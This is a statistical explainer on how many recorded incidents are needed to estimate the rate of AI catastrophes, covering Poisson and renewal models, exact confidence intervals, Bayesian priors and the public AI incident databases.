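# How many incidents it takes to estimate the rate of AI catastrophes

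## What an event rate is and how a record is used to estimate it

An event rate is the number of events to expect in a given amount of time or activity, such as house fires per year or fatal crashes per hundred million miles driven. Insurers, engineers and regulators estimate such rates from records of past events. Several organisations now keep public records of harm involving artificial intelligence (AI), which could be used in the same way, but the worst harms are rare, so any record of them contains few incidents. Suppose a record contains five serious incidents in ten years. Dividing five by ten gives an estimate of 0.5 incidents per year, but with so few incidents the true rate could be much higher or lower.

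The obvious estimate is 0.5 incidents per year. That calculation is right under a fairly strong assumption about how the incidents arise, but even then the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.2 per year, a sevenfold range.

### Events, exposure and rates

An event is one dated occurrence of the kind the analyst is counting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model does to many people. The choice can change a count by orders of magnitude. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of a public database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 12 entries. An automated count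 of the individual harms in those entries gave between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from two entries that each summarised many cases.

Exposure is the amount of time or activity in which events could occur, measured in years, miles driven, or hours of AI use. The rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, where "expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same history. Five events in ten years give an estimated rate of 0.5 per year. If people used the systems for two billion hours over those ten years, the same five events give an estimate of 2.5 per billion hours.

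Those two rates can move in opposite directions. In the same chatbot study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful conversations in the United States rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the exposure, rose from about 4 million to 12 million. So harm per year went up by two thirds while harm per conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33. (The fall comes entirely from OpenAI's figures on how often ChatGPT's responses were acceptable, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot. Once they allowed for error in all four totals, their simulation gave only a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.)

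In this report, a catastrophe is an event whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, and a rate of catastrophes has no meaning without that threshold. Sidhu and colleagues recount that an earlier version of New York's law on frontier AI set the threshold at death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. Raising it from 100 people to 10,000 would define a different and presumably much lower rate.

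### Two models of when events happen

Calculating a margin of error from a count requires a model of how events are distributed over time. The simplest is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently, so the time since the last event doesn't help predict the next. At a constant rate of 0.5 events per year, the chance of no events in the next year is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, so the chance of at least one is 39%, whether the last event happened yesterday or four years ago.

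A renewal process is more flexible because the gaps between events can follow a distribution of any shape, as long as each gap is drawn independently from the same one. Suppose each gap is equally likely to be any length between one and three years. The average gap is two years, so the long-run rate is again 0.5 per year. But the chance of an event in the coming year is zero just after an event and 100% once two years have passed without one. The Poisson process is the special case in which the gaps follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few very long ones.

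Two numbers describe how far a process departs from the Poisson case, and both equal 1 for a Poisson process. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps between events divided by their mean. It is about 0.29 when gaps are equally likely to be any length between one and three years. The dispersion index is the variance of event counts over long periods divided by their mean. Over a century at 0.5 events per year, both processes average about 50 events, but the standard deviation is about 7 for the Poisson process and 2 for the more regular one, whose dispersion index is about 0.08.

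### Likelihood

Suppose the five events occurred 1.5, 3, 5.5, 8 and 9 years into the ten-year record. The likelihood of a candidate rate is the probability of that record if the candidate were the true rate (strictly a probability density, since the dates are exact). Under a Poisson process with rate $\lambda$, each event contributes a factor of $\lambda$, and each stretch of $s$ years without an event contributes a factor of $e^{-\lambda s}$, the probability that no event occurs in that time. These stretches add up to ten years, so the likelihood is $\lambda^5 e^{-10\lambda}$.

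For a rate of 0.5 this gives 0.03125 × 0.00674, or 0.00021. For a rate of 1 it gives 1 × 0.000045. The record is therefore 4.6 times as probable under a rate of 0.5 as under a rate of 1. It is about as probable under a rate of 0.2 as under a rate of 1. Only the ratios matter, since the absolute values depend on the unit of time. Calculating the odds that the rate is 0.5 rather than 1 would also require a view of how plausible each rate was beforehand.

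The maximum-likelihood estimate is the parameter value under which the observed record would have been most probable. For $n$ events in exposure $T$, the logarithm of the likelihood is $n\log\lambda - \lambda T$. Its slope is $n/\lambda - T$, which reaches zero at

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{T}.$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore 5/10, the same as the obvious answer. If the rate is constant, the estimate depends only on the count and the exposure, not on the dates.

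For other models the dates do matter, and there is one formula that covers nearly all of them. Write $\lambda(t \mid H_t;\theta)$ for the rate at time $t$, given the history $H_t$ of everything before it and a set of parameters $\theta$. *Estimation*, a section of an online statistics textbook, gives the log-likelihood of events at times $t_1,\dots,t_n$ as

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\lambda(t_i \mid H_{t_i};\theta) - \int_0^T \lambda(t \mid H_t;\theta)\,dt.$$

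The sum is large when the model's rate is high at the times when events happened. The integral is the model's total rate over the whole record, and subtracting it penalises a model whose rate is high everywhere. A model therefore has to fit both the quiet periods and the events. The same formula applies, with a different $\lambda$, to a patterned process or one in which events set off further events.

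### How wrong the estimate could be

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, over many records from the same process. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, $\lambda T$, and dividing the count by $T$ gives an estimate with standard error

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\lambda) = \sqrt{\lambda/T}.$$

Substituting the estimated 0.5 for the unknown $\lambda$ gives a standard error of 0.22 per year. The relative standard error, which is the standard error as a fraction of the true rate, is then about 45%. For a constant rate, it equals one over the square root of the expected number of events.

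A confidence interval turns this into a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated records, and the usual approximation is

$$\hat\lambda \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat\lambda).$$

Here the approximation gives a range of 0.06 to 0.94 per year. It is poor with so few events because the errors are lopsided, since the rate can be much higher than the estimate but cannot be negative. An exact method finds the low rate at which five or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the high rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. These two rates are the ends of the range given at the start, 0.16 to 1.17 per year.

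Could a cleverer method squeeze more out of the same five events? Fisher information measures how sharply the data single out a parameter value. It is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the true value, and for a constant rate it comes to

$$I(\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d^2\ell}{d\lambda^2}\right] = \frac{T}{\lambda}.$$

A sharp peak means that nearby rates fit noticeably worse, while a flat one means that many rates fit almost equally well. The Cramér–Rao bound turns this curvature into a limit: no unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, can have a variance below the inverse of the information,

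$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda) \ge \frac{1}{I(\lambda)}.$$

In the example the information is 20, so an unbiased estimate can have a variance no smaller than 0.05 and a standard error no smaller than 0.22. The simple estimate $n/T$ achieves both. A smaller standard error requires more exposure, information from outside the record, or a biased estimate.

This assumes that the Poisson model is correct. Suppose instead that serious incidents stem from underlying flaws, and that each flaw is equally likely to cause one incident or three. Ten years might still bring five incidents on average, but the dispersion index is now 2.5 and the true standard error is 0.35. An analyst using the Poisson formula would still report 0.22, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

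Missing events do a different kind of damage. If the detection probability, the chance that an event which happened enters the record, is one half, then $n/T$ settles on half the true rate however long the record grows. (Many AI incidents never reach a public database at all.)

### Four different things to estimate

People who ask for "the rate" may want any of four quantities, and five events are worth a different amount for each.

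The average rate over the period is the easiest. Five events locate it to within a factor of two or three in either direction.

The chance of at least one event next year depends on the type of process as well as its average rate. Under a constant-rate Poisson process, the chance is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, which gives 39%, with a range of 15% to 69% from the interval above. Under the renewal process with gaps of one to three years, it is 50%, because the last event was a year ago. The process may also be non-stationary, meaning that its rate or other parameters change over time. A rate that climbed steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 per year would also average 0.5 and produce about five events, but the chance for next year would be at least 55%. The record of five events fits all three models reasonably well, so a forecast needs enough data to choose between them, in addition to the data needed to estimate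 the average rate.

Regularity is harder to establish. Five events leave only four complete gaps, in this case 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1 years. Their coefficient of variation is low, at 0.4, but a Poisson process, which has no pattern, produces four gaps at least this even in about one record in fifteen. The gaps are therefore weak evidence of a two-year cycle.

The last quantity is the rate of events far worse than any in the record. If each of the five incidents injured a handful of people, none killed a thousand, so $n/T$ gives a rate of zero for incidents that severe, which is not credible. Another ten years of small incidents would make the estimate of the average rate more precise but barely improve the estimate for these worse events. Estimating their rate requires either enough exposure for some catastrophes to happen or an assumption about how quickly frequency falls as severity rises.

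### The public records of AI incidents

Most of the public data is in three collections. The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, whose editors build it mainly from news articles that people submit. The highest incident number on its home page in mid-November 2026 was 1828. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which gathers news stories automatically and sorts them with language models. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if it actually injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure,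 violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot just before it hurts someone, the AIID guide treats that as an incident, but the OECD's definitions make it a hazard. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, including a hazard entry for Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction. The third collection, AIAAIC (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is an independent public-interest project. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, covers sudden events that become public, take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or could cause harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes AIAAIC's taxonomy of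 harms as drawing on more than 2,000 incidents.

The three databases overlap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged them, dropped AIM entries without actual harm and combined records of the same event, which left 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. If incidents occurred at a constant Poisson rate, 9,001 of them would be enough to estimate it to within about 1%. But that would be the rate at which incidents of every severity entered these databases, which depends partly on who submits them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024, of which a single editor had submitted 149. The database's *About* page has since credited the same editor with 902.

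Incident dates are also a weak point. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. For the others they used the date under which a database lists the incident, which may be the date of a lawsuit or a news article. Such errors matter little when estimating a constant rate, but they make any estimate of the gaps between events unreliable.

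## How many events a constant rate needs

Five events gave a relative standard error of about 45%, and 9,001 would give about 1%. Both figures follow from a simple rule, which can also be used to calculate how many events are needed for an acceptable error.

### The rule

For a Poisson process with a constant rate, the estimate $n/T$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{\lambda/T}$, the smallest that any unbiased estimate can have. Dividing by the rate gives the relative standard error:

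$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat\lambda)}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{T}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda T}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The last step replaces the expected number of events, $\lambda T$, which nobody knows, with the number that actually occurred. Setting the result equal to a target error $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A relative error of 50% therefore takes 4 events, 25% takes 16 and 10% takes 100. Halving the error takes four times as many events.

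These are typical errors, and with a large count, roughly a third of estimates miss the true rate by more than one standard error. For a 95% chance of being within 10% of the true rate, an estimate needs $(1.96/0.1)^2$, or about 384 events.

The same rule follows from the gaps between events. In a Poisson process, each gap has a mean and a standard deviation of $1/\lambda$. The time until the $n$th event is the sum of $n$ gaps, so its mean is $n/\lambda$. Because the gaps are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{n}/\lambda$. The standard deviation divided by the mean is again $1/\sqrt{n}$. This relative error comes from variation in the gaps, and it shrinks as $n$ grows because long and short gaps partly cancel.

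### Why years matter only through events

The relative standard error of an estimated rate depends on the number of events, not the length of the record. Ten events in one year give an estimated rate of 10 per year, and ten events in a thousand years give 0.01 per year, but both estimates have a relative standard error of 32%. A longer record reduces this error only because it tends to contain more events.

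Sixteen events take about 16 years to accumulate at a rate of one per year, 160 years at one per decade and 1,600 years at one per century. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, tabulated the same problem for financial risk. If an event has a 1% chance of occurring in each period, an estimate of that probability from 100 periods of data has a standard error of 0.995 percentage points, about as large as the probability itself. With 1,000 periods, in which ten events are expected, the standard error is still 0.315 points.

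Exposure can also grow by watching more systems at once. A hundred power stations observed for one year should produce as many events as one station observed for a century, provided that they share the same rate and fail independently. AI systems accumulate hours of use very quickly, which helps with common failures. (Copies of one model share its flaws, though, so their failures may not be independent.)

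### Exact intervals for small counts

For small counts the exact interval, which F. Garwood published in 1936, is a better guide than the standard error. As McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* sets out, its 95% limits for the expected number of events are

$$\mu_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.025}(2n), \qquad \mu_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.975}(2n+2),$$

where $\chi^2_p(k)$ is the value below which a chi-square variable with $k$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $p$. Dividing both limits by $n$ expresses them as multiples of the estimate, which makes them valid for any exposure.

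| Events | Relative standard error | Exact 95% interval, as multiples of the estimate | Plus-or-minus formula, as multiples of the estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 0.025 to 5.57 | −0.96 to 2.96 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.21 to 2.92 | −0.13 to 2.13 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.32 to 2.33 | 0.12 to 1.88 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 to 1.84 | 0.38 to 1.62 |
| 30 | 18% | 0.67 to 1.43 | 0.64 to 1.36 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.22 | 0.80 to 1.20 |

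The first row is easy to check by hand. If the expected number of events is 0.0253, the chance of seeing at least one is $1 - e^{-0.0253}$, or 2.5%. If it is 5.57, the chance of seeing one or none is $e^{-5.57}(1 + 5.57)$, also 2.5%. So after a single event the true rate could plausibly be a fortieth of the estimate or more than five times it. (A record with no events needs different treatment, since any multiple of zero is zero.)

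It takes at least twelve events to estimate a rate to within a factor of two, meaning that both 95 percent confidence limits fall between half and twice the estimate. *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists these limits as multiples of the estimate for every count from 1 to 99. With twelve events, the limits are 0.517 and 1.747 times the estimate. With eleven, the lower limit is 0.499, just under half.

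The upper limit drops below twice the estimate sooner, at eight events. The other four are needed only to make a rate below half the estimate implausible. The upper limit matters for safety because the usual worry is that the true rate is higher than the record suggests.

Statistical agencies have settled on similar numbers. The CDC withholds cancer rates based on fewer than 16 cases, the count at which the relative standard error reaches 25%, according to its *Suppression of Rates and Counts*. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, describes how the US National Center for Health Statistics recently lowered its minimum for death rates from 20 deaths to 10. The center now also requires that the 95% interval be no wider than 160% of the rate. Ten deaths give a width of 136%, and even eight would meet the requirement.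 Both agencies set their minimums partly to protect confidentiality, not just to ensure precision.

### Where the plus-or-minus formula fails

The last column of the table approximates the interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With three or fewer events, this interval includes negative rates. With five, its upper limit is 1.88 times the estimate, but the correct limit is 2.33 times.

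Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, measured how often the approximation works. They simulated many records of the same length for an event with a one-in-a-million chance per trial, then counted how often each type of interval contained the true probability. With five events expected, the approximate 95% interval contained it 87.0% of the time, compared with 92.6% for ten expected events and 93.1% for thirty. The exact interval contained it 98.0% of the time with five expected events and 95.5% with thirty.

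Nearly all of the formula's failures also make the hazard look rarer than it is, which is the wrong direction for a safety estimate to err. When five events are expected, about 12.5% of records will contain two or fewer by chance. A low count reduces both the estimate and the standard error calculated from it, so the interval is too low and too narrow. With two events, its upper limit is 4.8 expected events, below the true value of 5. Records with too many events cause a miss only about 0.5% of the time.

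The problem nearly disappears if the analyst fixes the number of events in advance and keeps observing until they have occurred. In Bai and Lam's simulations of that design, the same formula succeeded about 95.7% of the time with only five events. The design is sensible for testing software for minor failures, but not for catastrophes, because the analyst would have to let several happen.

Ten events is therefore a rough minimum for the formula, and a fairly lenient one. Kochanek and colleagues advise using it for death rates only when there are at least about 100 deaths. Patil and Kulkarni (2012), in *Comparison of Confidence Intervals for the Poisson Mean*, compared nineteen methods and recommended against the formula in all applications. They did so even though they had rounded the ends of each interval outward to whole numbers, which makes the interval contain the true mean more often.

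Critics also fault the exact interval for being wider than necessary. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (Porter, 2025) recommends it anyway. Several shorter alternatives also contain the true rate at least as often as promised, but they behave strangely. With some of them, a higher confidence level can produce a narrower interval. For a record of serious incidents, the extra width seems a minor drawback, and a computer finds the exact limits instantly.

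### Prior knowledge, measured in events

Everything so far uses only the record. Bayesian methods combine the record with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the record. These methods can produce a narrow range from a handful of events, so the rule may seem not to apply to them.

For a Poisson rate the convenient choice is a gamma prior, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. Multiplying it by the likelihood of $n$ events in exposure $T$ gives

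$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda} \times \lambda^{n}e^{-\lambda T} = \lambda^{(a+n)-1}e^{-(b+T)\lambda}.$$

This is another gamma distribution, with $a+n$ in place of $a$ and $b+T$ in place of $b$. Its mean is $(a+n)/(b+T)$, and its standard deviation divided by its mean is $1/\sqrt{a+n}$. The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of $a$ events in exposure $b$. A relative error of 25% still requires 16 events, but the prior counts as $a$ of them.

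Extra events from a prior narrow the range of the estimate whether or not the prior is accurate. Combining the record of five events in ten years with a prior worth 11 events in 22 years gives an estimate of 16/32, or 0.5 per year, with a relative error of 25%. If the prior is instead worth 11 events in 110 years, the estimate falls to 16/120, or 0.13 per year, and the relative error is still 25%. The 95% range is then 0.08 to 0.21 per year, which is far too low if the true rate is 0.5.

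Priors designed to express ignorance add very little information. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, is equivalent to observing one event in zero time. The Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, is equivalent to half an event. With five events in ten years, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% range of 0.19 to 1.10 per year, compared with 0.16 to 1.17 from the exact method. The narrower intervals are less reliable, however. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) calculated how often each type of interval contains the true value for expected counts from 0.1 to 75. Intervals based on the Jeffreys prior did so 95.0% of the time on average but only 90.5% in the worst case, while the exact interval never fell below 95%.

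The most obvious source of a more informative prior is a record of similar systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a worked example that estimates how often a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply. Its prior comes from a 2005 study of US plants and is equivalent to 1.58 events in 43.96 reactor-years. The plant's own record has one event in 9.2 years, or 0.109 per year. Combining the two gives 2.58 events in 53.16 years, or 0.049 per year. The relative error falls from 100% to 62%, which still leaves a wide range.

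A national study can be worth less than two events because records from other systems are informative only to the extent that the systems resemble each other. If the rates of comparable systems have a standard deviation equal to a fraction $c$ of their mean, then knowing every one of those rates perfectly is only about as informative as $1/c^2$ events. More years of data from the other systems cannot raise this limit, which is four events if $c$ is 50% and 1.58 if $c$ is about 80%.

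Sometimes a system has no record to estimate from. Vedros, in *System Initiating Event Frequency Estimation using Uncertain Data*, builds a prior for a new nuclear safety system from related data, taking account of how applicable each source is. In a simple version, an analyst might give data from a related technology a weight of one tenth, so that 20 events in 40 years count as two events in four years. An analyst could use data from other technologies to estimate the rate of AI catastrophes in the same way, but the weight would be a matter of judgement and would largely determine the estimate.

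An expert's confidence about a rate can also be expressed as a number of observed events. An expert who is 95% sure that a rate lies within a factor of two of some figure is claiming as much knowledge as observing about a dozen events would provide. Being 95% sure to within a factor of ten is equivalent to observing about two. It seems reasonable to ask what evidence the expert has for the claim.

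Theory can help far more than any of these. Lo and Mueller note that one type of total solar eclipse occurs only 49 times in 10,000 years, yet astronomers predict each one with great accuracy because they understand the orbits. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule limits what people can learn by counting events. A tested model of how a failure happens could give a precise rate without a long record, but the precision would depend on the evidence for the model.

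### How much precision a decision needs

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on how far it is from the rate at which the decision would change. Suppose two events have occurred in ten years, each costing $1 billion, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would prevent any more. The safeguard pays for itself if the rate is above 0.01 per year. The estimate is 0.2, with an exact range of 0.024 to 0.72, so two events are enough to justify the safeguard. If it cost $100 million a year, the break-even rate would be 0.1, half the estimate. Showing that the rate is above 0.1 would take about a dozen events, or about 60 years at the estimated rate.

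An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to decide whether a hazard deserves attention, to rank hazards whose rates differ by orders of magnitude, and to approve precautions that cost far less than the harm. Two events are enough for this accuracy, because the exact confidence limits are then 0.12 and 3.6 times the estimated rate.

Planners can also design for the whole range of plausible rates instead of a single estimate. Caunhye and Alem (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling*, did this for disaster relief in Rio de Janeiro, using records of floods and landslides from 2000 to 2018. They treated the Poisson mean for rare disasters as uncertain and chose plans that would work across its range. In their tests, these plans performed better on average and more consistently than plans from standard methods.

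An estimated rate usually needs to be accurate to within a factor of two, which takes about a dozen events, to decide how large an emergency team to keep, how much money to hold in reserve, or whether a system meets a safety limit close to that rate. Comparing two systems takes more events, because both estimates have error. Kochanek and colleagues report death rates of 39.5 and 20.1 per 100,000 for two groups of American girls aged 1 to 4, based on 50 and 86 deaths. The 95% intervals, 29.3 to 52.1 and 16.1 to 24.8, came close to overlapping even though one rate was nearly twice the other.

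Pricing insurance and detecting small differences in safety require an error of 10% or less, which means at least a hundred events and often many more. Insurers have traditionally required 1,082 claims before relying entirely on a group's own record. With that many claims, $(1.645/0.05)^2$, the estimated claim rate has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true rate. *A Note on Full Credibility for Estimating Claim Frequency* accepts this standard for claim frequency if the insured risks are alike, independent and Poisson. Raising the 90% to 95% increases the requirement to about 1,537 claims. When claims are not Poisson, an actuarial textbook's *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* multiplies either figure by the dispersion index.

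## How many events are needed when gaps between events follow a pattern

The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule holds for a Poisson process, but many hazards don't behave like one. A geological fault builds up strain for decades and releases it in an earthquake, so large earthquakes on one fault may come at fairly even intervals. Other events come in bursts separated by long quiet spells. A renewal process can describe either pattern. Regular gaps make the average rate easier to estimate, but establishing that the gaps are regular usually takes many more events.

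### Why the time since the last event can matter

Large earthquakes have struck the Mojave section of California's San Andreas fault about every 135 years on average, most recently in 1857. *A More Realistic Earthquake Probability Model Using Long-Term Fault Memory* (Neely, Salditch and colleagues, 2022) compares forecasts of the chance of another within 30 years. A Poisson process gives 20%, whatever the starting year. Two renewal models fitted to the same record give 34% for the 30 years starting in 2022, because 165 years had passed since the last large earthquake.

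The table shows the same effect for events that happen once every two years on average. It gives the chance of at least one event in the coming year under a Poisson process and two versions of the Weibull model, explained in the next part.

| Time since the last event | Poisson process | Regular gaps (Weibull, shape 2) | Bursty gaps (Weibull, shape 0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39% | 18% | 63% |
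| One year | 39% | 45% | 34% |
| Three years | 39% | 75% | 24% |

After three years without an incident, another is more likely to happen soon if incidents come at regular intervals, but less likely if they come in clusters. An analyst who knows only the average rate can't tell which pattern applies.

### Three models of the gaps

In the Weibull model, which is common in engineering, the probability that a gap lasts longer than $x$ is

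$$S(x) = e^{-(x/\beta)^k}.$$

The scale $\beta$ stretches or shrinks all the gaps, and the shape $k$ determines how the rate changes after each event. At time $x$ after the last event, the rate is $(k/\beta)(x/\beta)^{k-1}$. When $k = 1$, the rate is constant and the events form a Poisson process. When $k$ is above 1, the rate rises until the next event, as it might for a part that wears out, and when $k$ is below 1, it falls. The coefficient of variation of the gaps is 0.52 for $k = 2$ and 2.2 for $k = 0.5$.

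The gamma model has a density proportional to $x^{k-1}e^{-\nu x}$. If $k$ is a whole number, each gap is the total time taken by $k$ steps in a row, each happening at a constant rate $\nu$. A machine that breaks down at every fourth random shock would have gamma gaps with shape $k = 4$. The coefficient of variation is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.5 for this machine.

The Brownian passage time model comes from a picture of how earthquakes happen. Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues (1999), in *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities*, describe a load that rises steadily on average but with random ups and downs. When it reaches a threshold an earthquake occurs, and the load drops back to its starting level. For an average gap $\mu$ and a coefficient of variation $c$, the density of the gaps is

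$$f(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{2\pi c^2 x^3}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2c^2\mu x}\right).$$

*A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes* (Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg, 2002) describes a rate that is zero immediately after an event, peaks near the average gap and then settles at a constant level.

With the same average gap and coefficient of variation, the models give similar forecasts until about one average gap has passed since the last event, and then they diverge. If the average gap is two years and $c$ is 0.5, the Brownian rate eventually settles at 1 per year, the gamma rate climbs towards 2 per year and the Weibull rate rises without limit. So the choice of model matters most when an event is overdue, but few gaps in any record last long enough to show which model is right. Ellsworth and colleagues thought the earthquake data available in 1999 were too sparse to choose between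 such models, although they rejected the Poisson process.

### The likelihood of a record with incomplete gaps

A record nearly always starts and ends partway through a gap. Let $a$ be the wait from the start of the record to the first event, $x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}$ the complete gaps, and $b$ the time from the last event to the end. If the record starts at a random moment, its likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{S(a)}{\mu}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} f(x_i)\;S(b).$$

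Each complete gap contributes its density. The last gap is incomplete, so it contributes $S(b)$, the probability that a gap lasts at least $b$. The first event contributes $S(a)/\mu$, because events occur at an average rate of $1/\mu$ and the gap before the first one must have lasted at least $a$. For exponential gaps, the expression reduces to the Poisson likelihood $\lambda^n e^{-\lambda T}$.

For the five-event record from the first section, a Weibull model with a shape of 2 and an average gap of two years gives a likelihood of 0.0027, which is 13 times the Poisson likelihood at a rate of 0.5. This is weaker evidence of a pattern than the ratio suggests. Even if the Weibull model had been chosen in advance, a Poisson process could produce a ratio that large in up to one record in 13. Here the model was chosen to fit the gaps, which makes a large ratio more likely even when there is no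 pattern.

Leaving out the time since the last event can badly distort an estimate. Six known earthquakes on the Brigham City segment of Utah's Wasatch fault, the last in about 130 BC, gave an estimated average gap of 1,282 years and a coefficient of variation of 0.11. When Ellsworth and colleagues included the two thousand years without an earthquake since the last one, the estimates rose to 1,476 years and 0.31.

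Zhao and Nagaraja (2009), in *Fisher information in window censored renewal process data and its applications*, study a renewal process observed over a window of fixed length that starts at a random time. They derive the likelihood and the Fisher information, both exactly and for long windows, and illustrate the results with exponential, gamma and Weibull gaps. The results can be used to choose the best window length when the total observation time is fixed, as in a clinical trial for a disease with recurring events, such as lupus.

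For a Poisson process, only the total exposure matters, not the length of each window. When gaps follow a pattern, evidence about that pattern comes mainly from complete gaps. If each system fails about once a decade, a hundred systems watched for a year should produce about ten failures, enough for a rough average rate. But probably no system will fail twice, so the record will contain almost no evidence about whether failures are regular.

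### The error of the average rate

For a long record, the error of the average rate follows from adding up the gaps, as in the Poisson case, except that each gap now has a standard deviation of $c\mu$ instead of $\mu$. The relative standard error is therefore

$$\frac{c\mu\sqrt{n}}{n\mu} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A relative error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ events. An error of 25% requires 16 events from a Poisson process, where $c = 1$, but only 4 if $c$ is 0.5 and 64 if $c$ is 2. For a renewal process, $c^2$ is also the long-run dispersion index, so multiplying by $c^2$ is the same adjustment actuaries make to their standard of 1,082 claims.

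An analyst can claim the smaller error only with good reason to believe that $c$ is below 1. The four complete gaps in the example have a measured coefficient of variation of 0.4, and using that value would cut the relative error of the rate from 45% to 18%. But if the process is really Poisson, the reported error would be less than half the true one.

### The shape takes more events than the rate

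How many gaps does it take to be sure of a pattern? Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias*, set out the Fisher information for the Weibull model. Its inverse gives the estimated shape a variance of $6k^2/(\pi^2 n)$ for $n$ complete gaps, and so a relative standard error of

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat k)}{k} = \frac{\sqrt{6}}{\pi\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.78}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

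Although this is smaller than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a Poisson rate, the shape needs to be known much more precisely than a rate to be useful. Knowing a rate to within a factor of two is enough for many decisions, but a shape within a factor of two of 1 could be anywhere from the bursty column of the table above to the regular one.

A power calculation makes this concrete. Suppose an analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting a pattern, using a test that wrongly reports one in 5% of Poisson records. The logarithm of the estimated shape has a standard error of about $0.78/\sqrt{n}$, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The true value must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to reach the threshold of the test, plus another 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time. This gives

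$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.78}{\ln k}\right)^2.$$

Stronger patterns take fewer gaps to distinguish from a Poisson process. A Weibull shape of 1.2 takes about 140 gaps, a shape of 1.5 about 30, and a shape of 2 about ten, although the formula is rough for so few gaps. At one event per decade, 30 gaps would take 300 years to record. With a shape of 1.5, the coefficient of variation is 0.68, so seven or eight events would be enough to estimate the average rate to within 25%.

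### Why short records look too regular

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the Weibull shape is also too high on average, by about $1.38k/n$. In Makalic and Schmidt's simulations of 100,000 records per length, estimates of a true shape of 1 averaged 1.17 with ten gaps, 1.08 with 20 and 1.03 with 50. *A revisit to maximum likelihood estimation of Weibull model parameters* (Truong, Mphekgwana and Pal, 2025) reports the same upward bias in simulations with 10 to 100 gaps. Ten gaps from a Poisson process therefore look slightly regular on average, and about 15% of such records give an estimated shape above 1.5.

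The bias is easy to correct, but the estimates remain scattered. With ten gaps, Makalic and Schmidt's adjustment lowers the average estimate from 1.17 to 1.01, while the typical error falls only from 0.39 to 0.30. The bias grows as the share of incomplete gaps rises.

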